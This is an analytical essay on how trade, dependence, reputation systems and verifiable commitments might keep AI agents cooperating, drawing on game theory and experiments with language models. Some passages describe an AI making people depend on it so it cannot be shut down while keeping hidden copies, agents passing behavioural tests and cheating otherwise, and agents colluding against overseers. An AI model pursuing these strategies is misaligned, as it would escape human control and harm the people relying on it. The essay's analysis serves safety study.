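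In Salib and Goldstein's model, each trade is worth 3 to each side, while a successful surprise attack is worth 5,000 but ends all trade. After 1,667 trades, peace is worth more than an attack. The model leaves out discounting, which gives later gains less weight. If each trade counts for δ times the one before, an endless series is worth 3/(1 − δ), which exceeds 5,000 only when δ is above 0.9994. Otherwise no number of trades is enough, so Salib and Goldstein are too optimistic when they say that including discounting would generally just mean that more trades were needed.

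This condition is easier to meet when the two sides trade more often, provided each trade is still worth 3. With one trade a day, each side must value next year at about 80 per cent of this year. With one trade an hour, about half of one per cent is enough. AI systems that trade with each other thousands of times a day could meet the condition easily, unless their trades are correspondingly smaller.

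Peace is also fragile when trade is worth only slightly more than an attack. If the future trades are worth 5,001, a side does better to strike first if it thinks the chance of being attacked is more than about one in a thousand. At 6,000 it can tolerate an even chance, and at 9,000 a chance of four in five. Salib and Goldstein recognise that this game too is a stag hunt. They think legal rights would help by signalling that people intend to cooperate, even if the law did not change the payoffs.

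The legal obstacle is smaller for A and B, because their owners, the freight company and the electricity supplier, can already sign contracts and sue each other. But those contracts protect the owners, and a system whose goals differ from its owner's may not count its owner's gains as its own.

### Trade and war between states

The idea has a much longer history among states. Salib and Goldstein cite a 1999 review by Katherine Barbieri and Gerald Schneider that found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as with conflict. They also cite research on Indian cities, where a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims is associated with less religious violence today. In a randomised experiment, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace.

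Counting the studies can't show whether trade makes war less likely, because countries that expect to stay at peace also have more reason to trade. The experiment avoids this problem and is the closest of these cases to a joint stake, but it measured how citizens voted rather than whether governments fought.

The standard counter-example is 1914, when European powers that traded heavily with each other went to war anyway. Salib and Goldstein say that fear of a rising rival arguably caused the First World War. They think trade avoids this danger because it creates new wealth instead of transferring it. In the earlier three-month example, B expected 140 from attacking at once and at most 110 from waiting, so trade worth more than 30 to B would have kept the peace. But once A was stronger, it could demand most of the later gains. B could then count only on the current month's trade, which would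 have to be worth more than 30 by itself.

The political scientist Dale Copeland offers another explanation of why trade sometimes fails to prevent war, arguing in *Economic Interdependence and War* (2014) that leaders care more about the trade they expect than about their current trade. The same is true in the ledger, because L counts future benefits lost. If A would need nine weeks to replace B's forecasts, L is normally 36. If A learns that B will stop selling in three weeks, L falls to 12 and A gains 23 by attacking, even though the two still trade as much as before.

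Dependence can even become a motive for war. If A can't manage without the forecasts and expects to lose them, it has a reason to seize B's forecasting program, which adds to the gain G. A system that had never used the forecasts would have no such reason. Two dependent systems should therefore be careful about letting a fixed-term contract near its end without talks about renewal.

### When one side needs the other less

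Nye and Robert Keohane, who developed the idea of interdependence in international relations, stressed that interdependence makes states vulnerable to each other. Farrell and Newman object that large networks tend to develop hubs, points with far more connections than the rest, and that these give some states lasting power over others. *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2021) defines weaponised interdependence as a condition in which an actor can use its place in a network to gain a bargaining advantage over others.

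A state with legal authority over a hub can collect information from what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or cut an opponent off from it, which they call the chokepoint effect. When the United States left the nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018, it threatened penalties against foreign firms, including some that might have had no presence in America. The threat was serious because America was important to the global financial network. A state with a central position also needs the authority to use it. On the internet, Farrell and Newman find, the United States could gather information but lacked the domestic institutions to demand that others be cut off.

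A similar imbalance could arise among AI systems. Suppose system H settles payments for twenty others, including B. Each gains 40 from the connection, and H earns 2 from each. If H cuts B off, H loses 2 and B loses 40, so H can demand almost 40 from B for staying connected. H would also lose 40 if all twenty left together, but this doesn't protect B, because leaving at the same time is as hard to arrange as any other boycott.

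Keohane and Nye expect such imbalances to shrink as others build connections around the hub. The weaker side can also make itself less attractive to attack. Salib and Goldstein suggest a device that would cripple the production of advanced AI chips if an AI system tried to take over, since this would probably harm the system more than it harmed people. Similarly, B could encrypt its forecasting program so that it stopped working if B went down. This lowers G instead of raising L. But such a device might go off by accident, and a rival could mistake it for preparation to attack.

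Using dependence to coerce others also encourages them to escape it. Ahmed and Chorev (2026), in *Strategic Autonomy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, write that the old assumption that economic integration restrains rivalry "has unraveled", and that most countries now want to depend less on others. The Bennett School's *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026) accuses the United States of using its control of global infrastructure to punish those who oppose it, and recommends open-source models as one way to rely less on foreign companies. If H coerces B, the other nineteen systems also have a reason to find substitutes. Once they do, they lose less by attacking H, so coercion that benefits H now may make it somewhat less safe later.

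States may find independence difficult. Ahmed and Chorev expect even the leading AI powers to keep relying on outside resources and partners, and the Bennett School points out that many specialised components have only a few manufacturers. But these obstacles are partly physical. A country may need years to build a chip factory, while an AI system may learn another's skill much faster.

### Dependence by design

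An agent can also make others depend on it. A might sell B cheap route planning until B's owner has closed its own planning department, and then raise the price. B would now lose a great deal by attacking A, but A would lose little by exploiting B. An AI system could do the same to people by taking over work in hospitals and power grids until switching it off would do too much harm, while keeping copies of itself elsewhere. An observer might mistake this for growing cooperation, but could tell the difference by asking what each side would lose if the other left.

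Making it easier to leave, for instance with standard data formats or a second supplier, reduces the risk of extortion but also lowers L, the loss that deters attack. Designers can avoid most of this trade-off because deterrence requires little dependence. In the worked example, a system that would lose 40 by breaking off has enough reason not to attack. Raising that loss to 400 adds little safety unless the temptation to attack could grow, and it gives the other side ten times as much to extort.

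### When a partner breaks down

Dependence exposes systems to each other's failures. If system A needs all ten of its suppliers every day, and each fails independently on 1 per cent of days, at least one is down on nearly 10 per cent of days. An intruder can also use the connections between systems to move from one to another. A sudden loss of service may look like an attack, and a system could start an unintended conflict by retaliating against a partner that had only broken down.

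One answer is for A to keep a three-day reserve of forecasts, which would carry it through most breakdowns and give it time to find out what had happened before it reacted. If replacing B took twelve weeks, L would be 48 and the reserve would lower it by less than 2, so A would still have no reason to attack. A complete duplicate of B would protect A better against accidents, but it would also remove A's reason to keep B running.

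In the third game, deep dependence leaves each side with 4,000 if peace holds and 500 if both attack. Without dependence, each side is certain to end up with 1,000. By this rough comparison, the ties are worth having if the chance of peace is better than one in seven. Counting the losses of hospitals and shops that would lose electricity in the fight would raise the required chance, perhaps by a lot.

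### Skills that a rival can learn

Suppose A would now need ten weeks to replace B, which makes L 40 and an attack unprofitable. A has been keeping B's forecasts and trains its own forecaster on them. If each week of training shortens the replacement time by a week, L falls to 32 after two weeks, and A gains 3 by attacking. The attack has become profitable because A needs B less, although B is no weaker and behaves as it did before.

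An AI company could face the same change with its own system. Suppose peace is worth 4,000 to the system. At first the system needs the company's machines and engineers, so attacking a peaceful company is worth only 1,500. Once it can run elsewhere and maintain itself, attacking might be worth 5,000. If the company expects this, it has a reason to act while the system still depends on it, just as a declining state has a reason to fight early.

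Salib and Goldstein reply that trade can continue even after one side becomes better at everything. They use comparative advantage, which compares what each side gives up to do a job. In their example, a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own taxes in half an hour, while an accountant would take an hour and charge $300. The lawyer still does better to hire the accountant, because doing the taxes herself would cost her $500 in lost fees.

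The same can be true of A and B. Suppose both owners need route plans and forecasts, the electricity supplier having repair vans to send out. In one processor-hour the systems can produce:

| | Route plans | or forecasts | Plans given up per forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 4 | 0.5 |

A is better at both jobs, but it gives up two plans to make a forecast, while B gives up only half a plan. If A gives B one plan for each forecast, A gains one plan from each exchange and B gains half a plan. Greater ability doesn't necessarily end this trade. If A became twice as fast at both jobs, it would still give up two plans to make a forecast, so B's help would be as useful as before.

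Copying removes the gains from trade because both systems then face the same trade-off between plans and forecasts. If B installs A's software, B becomes better at both jobs, but each system now gives up two plans to make a forecast, so neither gains by trading. The same happens if A learns to make 20 forecasts an hour, because A then gives up half a plan per forecast, as B does. Two systems that share a base model or train on each other's output may quickly come to face the same trade-off.

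Comparative advantage also fails to protect B if A can take the resources B uses. B produces four forecasts in an hour, and A would have to give up eight plans to make them itself. B's hour is therefore worth only eight plans to A, even if B gives the forecasts away. If A took over B's processors, it could produce ten plans in that hour. A would then gain more by removing B than by trading with it on any terms, unless it lost too much in the attack.

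Salib and Goldstein recognise that this limit applies to people. If an AI system is short of chips, it can give people energy and medicines in exchange for maintaining its servers, because people don't need advanced chips to live. If it is short of energy, people compete with it for that energy, and it may do better to let them starve. Salib and Goldstein suggest that the law could forbid AI systems from improving at valuable tasks in which people still have an advantage. Owners could similarly agree not to train their systems on each other's output, but this is useful only if each owner can check that the others comply.

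Two AI systems usually resemble the dangerous case, since both need processors. Their dependence on each other is more likely to last if each has something the other can neither copy nor seize, such as specialised equipment, a licence or private data. For example, B's forecasts might rely on live readings from the supplier's electricity meters, which A would still lack if it copied B's method.

However, that would make A dependent on the electricity supplier, not necessarily on B. If A disabled B and the supplier installed another forecaster the next morning, A would lose one day's forecasts. A would lose much more if the supplier refused to deal with it again, but the supplier would have to know that A was the attacker.

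## Reputation among agents that can copy and rename themselves

Reputation is information about an agent's past conduct that reaches partners who did not witness it. If A disables B, reputation adds to A's loss only when A's other trading partners hear about the attack and can tell that they are dealing with A.

### When helping a stranger pays

Researchers study reputation with the donation game. Two agents meet at random, and one of them, the donor, can give the other a benefit b at a smaller cost c to itself. The two will never meet again, so the recipient can't return the favour. The donor can still gain from helping through indirect reciprocity, in which an agent helps a stranger because others will learn of it and help that agent later.

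Suppose agents refuse anyone they know to have refused help, and help everyone else. A is the donor now and will be a recipient in its next encounter. Let q be the probability that its next partner knows what A did. If A refuses, it saves c, but with probability q its next partner refuses too, and A misses b. Helping therefore pays when

qb > c, or q > c/b.

Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring* and *The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, found that cooperation requires qb > c, where q is the probability that an agent's next partner knows its reputation, b is the benefit of receiving help and c is the cost of giving it. With a cost of 1 and a benefit of 2, q must be above 0.5. At q = 0.6, an agent that refuses to help saves 1 but loses 1.2 on average. At q = 0.4, it loses only 0.8, so it refuses. If the benefit is 5, a q above 0.2 is enough. An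 agent that gives its next encounter a weight of γ relative to this one cooperates only if γqb > c, so impatient agents need a higher q.

Nowak and Sigmund also simulated 100 players who each had a public image score, which rose by one when the player helped and fell by one when it refused. Each generation had 125 encounters, and players left offspring in proportion to their earnings. After 166 generations, every player's strategy was to help anyone with a score of zero or more.

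The result didn't last once the simulation included occasional random changes of strategy. When nearly everyone helps, a player that helps indiscriminately earns about as much as one that checks scores, so indiscriminate helpers can spread by chance. Cheats then exploit them until players that check scores take over again. Cooperation was more robust when cheats tried to invade more often, probably because the cheats kept indiscriminate helpers rare.

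### Judging why an agent refused

Image scoring has a more basic fault, because it penalises agents that refuse to help cheats. Suppose C has cheated everyone it met and now asks B for help. If B refuses, B's score falls, and its next partner may refuse B. If giving help takes 1 unit from an agent and receiving it adds 2, B saves 1 by refusing and expects to lose 2q, so B does better to help C whenever q is above one half. Honest agents help each other under the same condition, so when it holds, nobody carries out the refusals that were supposed to deter cheating.

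A better rule takes the reason for a refusal into account. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* divides a social norm into an action rule, which tells agents whom to help, and an assessment rule, which tells observers how to update reputations. One such norm is stern judging, the subject of Pacheco, Santos and Chalub (2006), in *Stern-Judging*. It differs from image scoring in how observers treat dealings with a cheat:

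| What the donor did | Image scoring | Stern judging |
|---|---|---|
| Helped a good agent | Good | Good |
| Refused a good agent | Bad | Bad |
| Helped a cheat | Good | Bad |
| Refused a cheat | Bad | Good |

Under stern judging, a good agent keeps its good reputation by refusing to cooperate with a bad one. Stern judging is one of the "leading eight" norms, which keep cooperation nearly complete once everyone follows them. All eight let a good agent refuse a bad one without losing its reputation.

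These norms need more information, because an observer judging B must know C's record as well as what B did. An observer that hasn't heard about C sees B turn away an apparently innocent stranger. Nakamura and Masuda (2011), in *Indirect Reciprocity under Incomplete Observation*, point out that earlier models had allowed for uninformed players but not for uninformed observers.

Reputation also requires observers to agree on who is good. Suppose D thinks C is good and E thinks C is bad. If B helps C, D approves and E disapproves, and if B refuses, the reverse happens. D and E now disagree about B too, and will then disagree about whoever deals with B next. As a remedy, Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues (2023) propose in *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* that agents keep a running score instead of a single good or bad label. One mistaken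 judgement is then less likely to change how they treat someone.

Language models do not seem to apply the stricter norms unprompted. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions*, asked GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge players in a three-player game, with 50 runs for each situation. Given only the rules and the players' reputations, both models approved of almost all cooperation and disapproved of almost all refusals, much as image scoring does. When the prompt explained that refusing can be justified, they approved more often of refusing two bad partners, but still seldom approved when only one was bad. A reputation system that relied on such judges could protect cheats.

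### Groups with one bad member

Wei and colleagues' findings about groups make the case of a single bad partner important. In their model, each of three players decides whether to pay 1 into a common fund. The fund grows by a factor of R, and all three share it equally, whether or not they paid. Each player has a good or bad reputation that everyone knows.

When R is 2, 656 combinations of a norm and a cooperative strategy can resist invasion by other strategies. When R is 1.1, and cooperating brings little gain, only 128 can. All of these follow the rule "all good, help; one bad, halt". A good player contributes if both partners are good and withholds if exactly one is bad. Stopping only when most of the group is bad is too late, because cheats have already profited by then.

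The rule would stop many projects in large groups. If 5 per cent of agents have bad reputations and groups form at random, an agent's partners will all have good reputations 90 per cent of the time in a group of three, but only 38 per cent of the time in a group of twenty. In the remaining cases, the project stops. Wei and colleagues checked the rule in groups of three and four. Larger groups might need a way to exclude a member with a bad reputation and continue the project.

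Groups can also get stuck with mostly bad reputations. In the two-player game, reputations settle at the same level wherever they start. In groups, 12 of the 128 surviving combinations can settle at either of two levels, one with mostly good reputations and one with almost none. Below a tipping point, agents with bad reputations rarely meet the good partners they need to redeem themselves, or the norm gives them no way to do so. Groups can get stuck this way when observers wrongly mark agents down much more often than they wrongly mark them up. Forgiveness and a low rate of false accusation can therefore keep the whole group from collapsing, as well as protect innocent agents.

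### The donor game of 2024

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) tested whether language models would develop cooperative norms themselves. Twelve agents running the same model each started with 10 units. In each of twelve rounds, a donor could give up any share of its holdings, and the recipient received twice that amount. No two agents met more than once. The donor saw what its recipient had given in the previous round, what the recipient's partner in that round had given in the round before it, and so on for up to three steps.

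After the twelve rounds, the richer half survived. Six new agents then read the survivors' strategies and wrote their own. This continued for ten generations, with five runs for each of three models. Average holdings rose over the generations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but not with Gemini 1.5 Flash or GPT-4o. One Claude agent in the first generation planned to open by giving 40 per cent of its holdings, and one in the tenth planned to give 62 per cent. In the corresponding GPT-4o examples, the opening gift fell from 20 per cent to 6 per cent.

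Two of the five Claude runs failed. Their first generations gave 44 and 47 per cent on average, compared with 50, 53 and 54 per cent in the successful runs. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that a society needs a minimum level of initial generosity, which would fit a stag hunt, though five runs are too few to establish a threshold.

When the donor saw only one step of history, Claude's gains shrank and the gains in some Gemini runs disappeared. The agents may have needed the longer history to judge why a recipient had given little. As Vallinder and Hughes note, the longer history may also just have shown them how generous the population was.

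The experimenters supplied accurate records, so the agents did not have to collect information and could not distort it. Newer models have long since replaced all three, and the differences between the original three are now mainly evidence that the choice of model matters.

### Gossip among self-interested agents

*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) replaced the accurate records with gossip. Nine agents played a donation game in which the donor could give up 1 unit so that the recipient gained 5. Each pair met once, for 36 encounters in total, and each agent was the donor four times. After each encounter the recipient posted a public message about the donor, choosing one of five tones that ranged from praise to harsh criticism. The prompts told every agent to be rational and far-sighted and to care only about its own payoff.

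The experimenters ran the game five times for each of eight models. In one version they told the agents that the game would continue indefinitely, and in another that it would end after 36 rounds. The table shows how often donors helped:

| Model | No gossip, no known end | Gossip, no known end | Gossip, known end |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% | 2% |
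| Kimi-K2 | 0% | 73% | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 0% | 94% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% | 54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% | 0% |

The first four, which Zhu and colleagues class as reasoning models, helped only when gossip could bring them rewards and the game had no known end, as the theory predicts for selfish agents. When the end is known, such agents have no reason to help in the last round, so they have none in the round before it, and so on back to the first, as in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. GPT-4o mini helped almost as often with a known end, so incentives explain little of its cooperation.

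Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found that reasoning models free-ride, but these results suggest that whether they do so may depend on whether cooperation benefits them. Cooperation also generally increased when Zhu and colleagues told agents to give more weight to the future. Tewolde and colleagues had not seen this effect in the narrower range of weights they tested.

Gossip was less effective in other games. When five agents played a version in which both partners chose at once, Llama 4 Maverick cooperated 17 per cent of the time. In an investment game, Kimi-K2 invested nothing with or without gossip. Tewolde and colleagues also found that reputation did poorly compared with other mechanisms. The prompts included the point that future agents might act on past messages, so the models did not have to discover that a reputation is valuable.

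### False gossip and bribes

Some of the gossip was false. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite praised a donor for cooperating when the donor had refused, and Qwen3-235B condemned one for refusing when it had helped. Cooperation continued despite these mistakes in most runs.

Zhu and colleagues then added two attackers that never helped, praised each other and falsely accused everyone else. With most models, the ordinary agents still earned more than the attackers. They compared reports with one another and with their own experience, and gradually stopped helping agents that kept refusing. A falsely accused agent also knew at once that its accusers were lying.

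Cooperation dropped sharply when the experimenters let agents send only a rating of 1 or 0 instead of sentences, unless the experimenters also explained which digit meant good. Several models did worse even with that explanation. Agents can use a sentence to explain why a donor refused, which observers need to know to judge the refusal.

Zhu and colleagues prove that truthful reporting can be part of an equilibrium, but only because a recipient's message does not affect its own payoff, so it gains nothing by lying. Even a small bribe would give it a reason to lie. Suppose a donor refuses to pay 1 and offers the recipient 0.5 to report that the donor helped. The recipient has already missed the benefit of being helped, so it does better to take the bribe. The donor saves half its cost and keeps its good reputation. If such bribes become common, good reports will no longer show who helped.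 A recipient could also demand extra payment by threatening to post a false complaint. The experiment gave agents no way to offer bribes or make such threats.

### Saving up a good name to spend it

An agent can also behave well for years and then cheat when the stakes are high. A good record is worth the future help it brings, and this puts a limit on how far others can trust its owner. In the game with a cost of 1 and a benefit of 5, suppose A alternates between giving and receiving, gives each round 0.99 of the weight of the one before, and can expect no help once it has cheated. Its future dealings are then worth

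(0.99 × 5 − 0.99² × 1)/(1 − 0.99²) ≈ 199.

A will not betray a partner that entrusts it with 150, but it will betray one that entrusts it with 300. If only 60 per cent of A's future partners would hear about a betrayal, the most a partner can safely entrust to it falls to about 100. If all of them would hear, but A gives each round only 0.9 times the weight of the one before, the limit is 19.

A thousand honest small trades are therefore weak evidence of how A will behave in a large one. A may even be making them to set up a later theft, since small trades build a record at little expense. A partner can protect itself by keeping the value of each deal below what the record is worth to A, or by asking for a deposit. If 300 is at stake and the record is worth 199, the deposit would have to exceed 101.

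A partner also has to guess how long A expects to keep trading. Cooperation among some language models collapses in games with a known end, which suggests that they recognise when their reputation no longer matters. An owner that plans to shut an agent down next week has the same reason to let it cheat, and can usually keep the date secret.

### New names and false crowds

The agents in these experiments kept one name throughout. On an open network, an agent with a bad record can often discard it by registering again. Suppose 80 per cent of partners would know the record attached to A's name, but A can change its name unnoticed 40 per cent of the time. The chance that a partner knows how A has behaved is then 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. If A loses 1 point by helping and gains 2 by being helped, this is just below the threshold of 0.5, so A does better to refuse.

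Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick analysed this problem in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001). If a community trusts newcomers, a cheat can pass as one by changing its name after every theft. The community therefore has to treat newcomers worse than established members until they have earned a good record, even though most of them are honest. Friedman and Resnick showed that no other arrangement does much better as long as new names are free.

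Agents in the donation game can deter renaming by refusing to help anyone that hasn't yet helped somebody. Suppose an agent gives its next encounter a weight of 0.9. If it refuses to help and changes its name, it saves 1 now but misses a later benefit worth 1.8. The rule also harms honest newcomers, because one whose first turn is as a recipient gets nothing that turn. A newcomer that will be a recipient fifty times loses 2 per cent of its benefits, but one that exists for a single job and will be a recipient only once loses them all. Many AI agents are closer to the second case, so distrust of newcomers could harm them far more than it harms people.

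The alternative is to charge for names. The fee must exceed what a cheat can take before it needs a new name, so it must rise with the amount members entrust to newcomers. A fee of 2 would protect the donation game, but a newcomer that could steal 50 would have to pay more than 50 to join. A refundable deposit is easier on honest newcomers, if they can afford to tie up the money.

When new names are easy to create, one agent can also pose as many. Suppose four of A's ten ratings are good. If A registers twenty more names and uses each to give itself a good rating, 24 of its 30 ratings are good, and its score rises from 40 to 80 per cent. Computer scientists call this a Sybil attack. John Douceur described it in 2002 and showed that, under realistic conditions, a network can't rule it out without a central authority to vouch for identities.

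Separate agents can achieve the same result by forming a cartel to praise each other. A registry could count only ratings that follow a paid trade, but cartel members can trade among themselves. If each trade costs 0.1 in fees, twenty false ratings cost 2, far less than the 30 that A could steal with a better score. Giving more weight to raters that other trusted agents vouch for makes this fraud harder, but it also gives honest newcomers less influence. A cartel could do more harm with false complaints where agents follow the rule "one bad, halt", because discrediting one member of a group would stop the whole group from cooperating.

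### Whose record is it?

Friedman and Resnick suggested that a trusted body could issue each person a single name that can't be replaced, without revealing who holds it. This works for people because each of them is one person. Software has no such natural unit. An owner can start a thousand copies of an agent in the morning and delete them by evening, so a registry has to decide what its records describe:

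| The record belongs to | Why cheating might cost something | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One running copy | That copy loses future partners | The owner deletes it and starts another |
| The model | Every copy of the model loses trust | Owners who did nothing wrong suffer for one who did |
| The owner | All of the owner's agents lose trust | The owner trades through another company |

A shared record is a strong deterrent only if each copy cares about the others. Suppose 100 copies share one record, and a theft by one of them earns it 50 but costs each of the other 99 copies 2 in lost trade. The group has a net loss of 148, but the thief still gains if it counts only its own job. An owner would count all of these losses, so attaching the record to the owner deters theft better, provided the owner can control its agents.

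Copying can also multiply the profit from a betrayal. A would not steal 50 if doing so ended future dealings worth 199. But suppose A's owner makes ten copies that all use A's name, and each steals 50 from a different partner at once. Together they take 500 before any partner can warn the others, and lose only the future dealings worth 199. A cryptographic key doesn't prevent this, because the owner can copy the key as easily as the program. Partners would need to see how much other trade is under way in A's name, or limit the total.

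When an agent forks, or splits into versions that then develop separately, the registry also needs a rule for which versions inherit the agent's record. If all of them do, the owner can duplicate a good reputation and sell it, but if none do, honest owners lose their records whenever they split an agent's work.

An owner can also change an agent without renaming it, by altering the model's weights (the numbers set during training) or just its instructions. If an owner replaced Mythos 5 with Opus 4.6 and kept the name, partners would expect the truces that Mythos 5 usually reached in Anthropic's coding experiment, but would face an agent much more likely to fight. A registry could reset the record after every change, but honest owners would then lose their agents' reputations with each security update, which would give them a reason to delay updates.

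### Identity schemes for agents

Alan Chan and colleagues proposed one answer in *IDs for AI Systems* (2024). Each running instance of a system, such as a single chat session, would carry an identifier that others could use to look up information about it. This might include safety certificates, past incidents and whom to contact to shut the system down. Chan and colleagues think such IDs are most useful where AI systems can have large effects, for example by making payments.

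An ID of this kind could help A's victims find the freight company. It also lets a record cover both an instance and the wider class of systems it belongs to, so a registry isn't limited to one row of the table. But partners still have to trust whoever supplies the information. A malicious agent can also operate without an ID, so the scheme restrains such agents only if enough others refuse to deal with anyone who lacks one.

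ERC-8004, a standard that developers proposed in 2025 and have since deployed on the Ethereum blockchain, has no central issuer. It provides three public registers: one for agents' identities, one for ratings from those who have dealt with them, and one for the results of independent checks. Anyone can confirm who controls an entry and that nobody has secretly altered its history. According to the standard's security notes, fake identities can still inflate ratings. Owners can also transfer their entries, so a buyer can acquire a good reputation that another agent earned.

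An agent's name and rating can stay the same when the program behind them changes. Partners who want to know whether the current program is the one that earned the record need evidence about the software itself.

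## Norms and commitments that can be checked

A promise changes what B does only if B can rely on it. In the three-month dispute over the processor pool, B expects 140 from attacking at once, and 150 from peace if A keeps a promise to share equally. If A breaks that promise after the first month, B gets only about 60, with 50 coming from the first month and 10 from fighting later. So B should wait only if it is at least 89 per cent sure that A will keep its word. A's assurances cannot make B that sure, because A would give them whether or not it meant them.

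B needs evidence that doesn't depend on A's honesty. A verifiable norm is a rule of conduct whose observance another party can check without trusting the agent it binds. The evidence may concern what an agent is, what it will do or what it has done:

| Question about A | Evidence | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| What is it? | Attestation of its software | How that software will behave |
| What will it do? | Proofs about its program, or tests | Whether that program really controls A, or what A does outside the tests |
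| What has it done? | Logs and certificates of cheating | What it will do next time |

Attestation is hardware-based cryptographic evidence of which software a machine is running. As a program loads, the processor computes a short fingerprint of it and signs the fingerprint with a key built into the chip. B checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the version it expects. If A's owner replaced Mythos 5 with Opus 4.6 under the same name, B would detect the change, provided the fingerprint covered the model's weights.

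B still has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and the evidence covers only one machine. The freight company could run a peaceful A on the attested machine and an aggressive copy somewhere else. A matching fingerprint also shows only that the program is the expected one, which tells B little if nobody knows how that program behaves when it could safely cheat. Logs of past conduct leave a similar gap, and they come too late if A's first attack disables B. The most useful evidence for B would be about what A will do.

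### Programs that read each other

Suppose A and B share the pool for a single hour. As before, each gets 2 if both divide it and 1 if both attack. If only one attacks, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. This time, each system submits a program that reads the other program's source code and then divides or attacks on its system's behalf.

Moshe Tennenholtz introduced this setting in 2004. One of his programs, CliqueBot, divides if the other program's code is identical to its own and attacks otherwise. If both systems submit CliqueBot, each gets 2. If A submits a program with different code, B's CliqueBot attacks, so A gets at most 1. The pair is a program equilibrium, an equilibrium between programs that choose their actions after reading each other's code. It supports cooperation in a single encounter without outside punishment, because B's program responds to any change in A's code.

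CliqueBot is stable but brittle. If B's programmer renames one variable, the two programs attack each other, even though their logic is the same. The freight company and the electricity supplier would have to agree on the exact text beforehand, and neither could correct a mistake in it alone. A pair of programs that always attack is also still an equilibrium.

In 2022 Andrew Critch and two co-authors described DupocBot (short for "defect unless proof of cooperation"), a program that tolerates such differences. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) study it in detail in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*. DupocBot searches for a mathematical proof, up to a set length, that the other program will divide the pool with it. It divides if it finds one and attacks otherwise. As long as the rules of proof never lead to a false conclusion, no program can exploit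 DupocBot, because it divides only with a partner that will divide too.

### Why two cautious programs don't wait for ever

Two DupocBots don't get stuck when they play each other, even though each divides only after proving that the other will. Each searches for a proof up to a given length, and there are only finitely many of these, so the search always ends. If each instead ran the other to see what it did, neither would ever finish. It is less obvious why the search for a proof should succeed.

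The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Under this theorem, if a formal system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then the system can prove the statement itself. The statement that both programs will divide meets this condition, because if it had a short enough proof, both programs would find the proof and divide.

The argument uses a sentence that refers to itself. Let L be the sentence "if L has a proof, then both programs divide". Suppose that L has a proof. Anyone can check that proof, so it is also provable that L has one. Combining this with L gives a proof that both programs divide. Both programs will find that proof, and so they divide. We have shown that if L has a proof, both programs divide. This is L itself, so L has a proof, and therefore both programs divide.

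Neither program has to wait for the other to move, because each can find the whole argument by itself. If the limit on proof length is too low for the argument to fit, both searches fail and both programs attack.

CupodBot looks more trusting but does worse. It divides unless it can prove that the other program will attack. When two CupodBots meet, a proof that both will attack would make both attack. This is enough for them to find such a proof, so they attack each other. When CupodBot meets DupocBot, CupodBot divides and DupocBot attacks. Duclaux and colleagues settled this case, previously an open problem, for their proof system. Swapping "divide" and "attack" throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length, and the same swap turns each of these programs into the other. The two must therefore act in opposite ways, and because no program can exploit DupocBot, it must be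 the one that attacks.

DupocBot can also fail to cooperate with a partner that would have cooperated. Suppose B's program searches for evidence that A is one particular enemy, finds none and therefore divides. To cooperate with B, A's program has to prove that B's search fails, and that proof may be longer than A's limit allows. Whether the proof is too long depends on an unsolved problem in logic.

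In practice, searching every proof up to a useful length takes far too much computation. Duclaux and colleagues prove what these programs would do instead of running them, and a computer checks their proofs. DupocBot shows that cautious agents with different code can cooperate in principle, but nobody could submit it to a real processor pool.

### When agents see only part of each other

Agents will rarely see each other's complete code. B may know only which company developed A, or how A responded to a few tests. Duclaux and colleagues therefore give each program a set of probabilities for what the other program might be. Each program adds up the probabilities of the programs it would cooperate with, and cooperates if the total is high enough. The total it requires is its level of caution.

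They tried this with eight programs in a prisoner's dilemma, and varied how much information each program received about its opponent. At a transparency of 0, a program received no information, and at 1 it received the exact identity of its opponent. With a caution level of 0.8, mutual defection was the only equilibrium outcome at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48, full cooperation became an equilibrium, and every population they simulated with replicator dynamics reached it.

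Less cautious programs needed less transparency to cooperate. At a caution level of 0.5, full cooperation began at a transparency of 0.14 when the programs learned about each other's behaviour, and at 0.07 when they learned about the text of each other's code. Programs that required certainty needed full transparency. Cooperation never fell as transparency rose, except in a few narrow ranges at low transparency, where populations cycled without settling.

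These thresholds apply to eight simple programs and would differ for others. They also depend on how the unsolved problem about failed searches is resolved. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still led to full cooperation, but there was no longer a single threshold. Duclaux and colleagues worry about their result because agents that can read each other may also find it easier to collude against the people overseeing them.

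They also prove that information is useless if A and B can each always replace their program with one that looks the same to the other but acts differently. Neither can respond to a difference it can't see, so the only equilibrium outcomes are those of the original game, which in the prisoner's dilemma means mutual defection. Behavioural tests have this weakness if A can recognise them, because A can then behave well in every test, however many B runs, and attack at any other time.

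### Language models that submit programs

Language models can read and write code, so researchers can now run experiments on games between programs, which they had studied mostly in theory. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) first tested whether models understand strategic code. They showed each model 239 human-written programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked it to predict whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against a partner that always cooperated.

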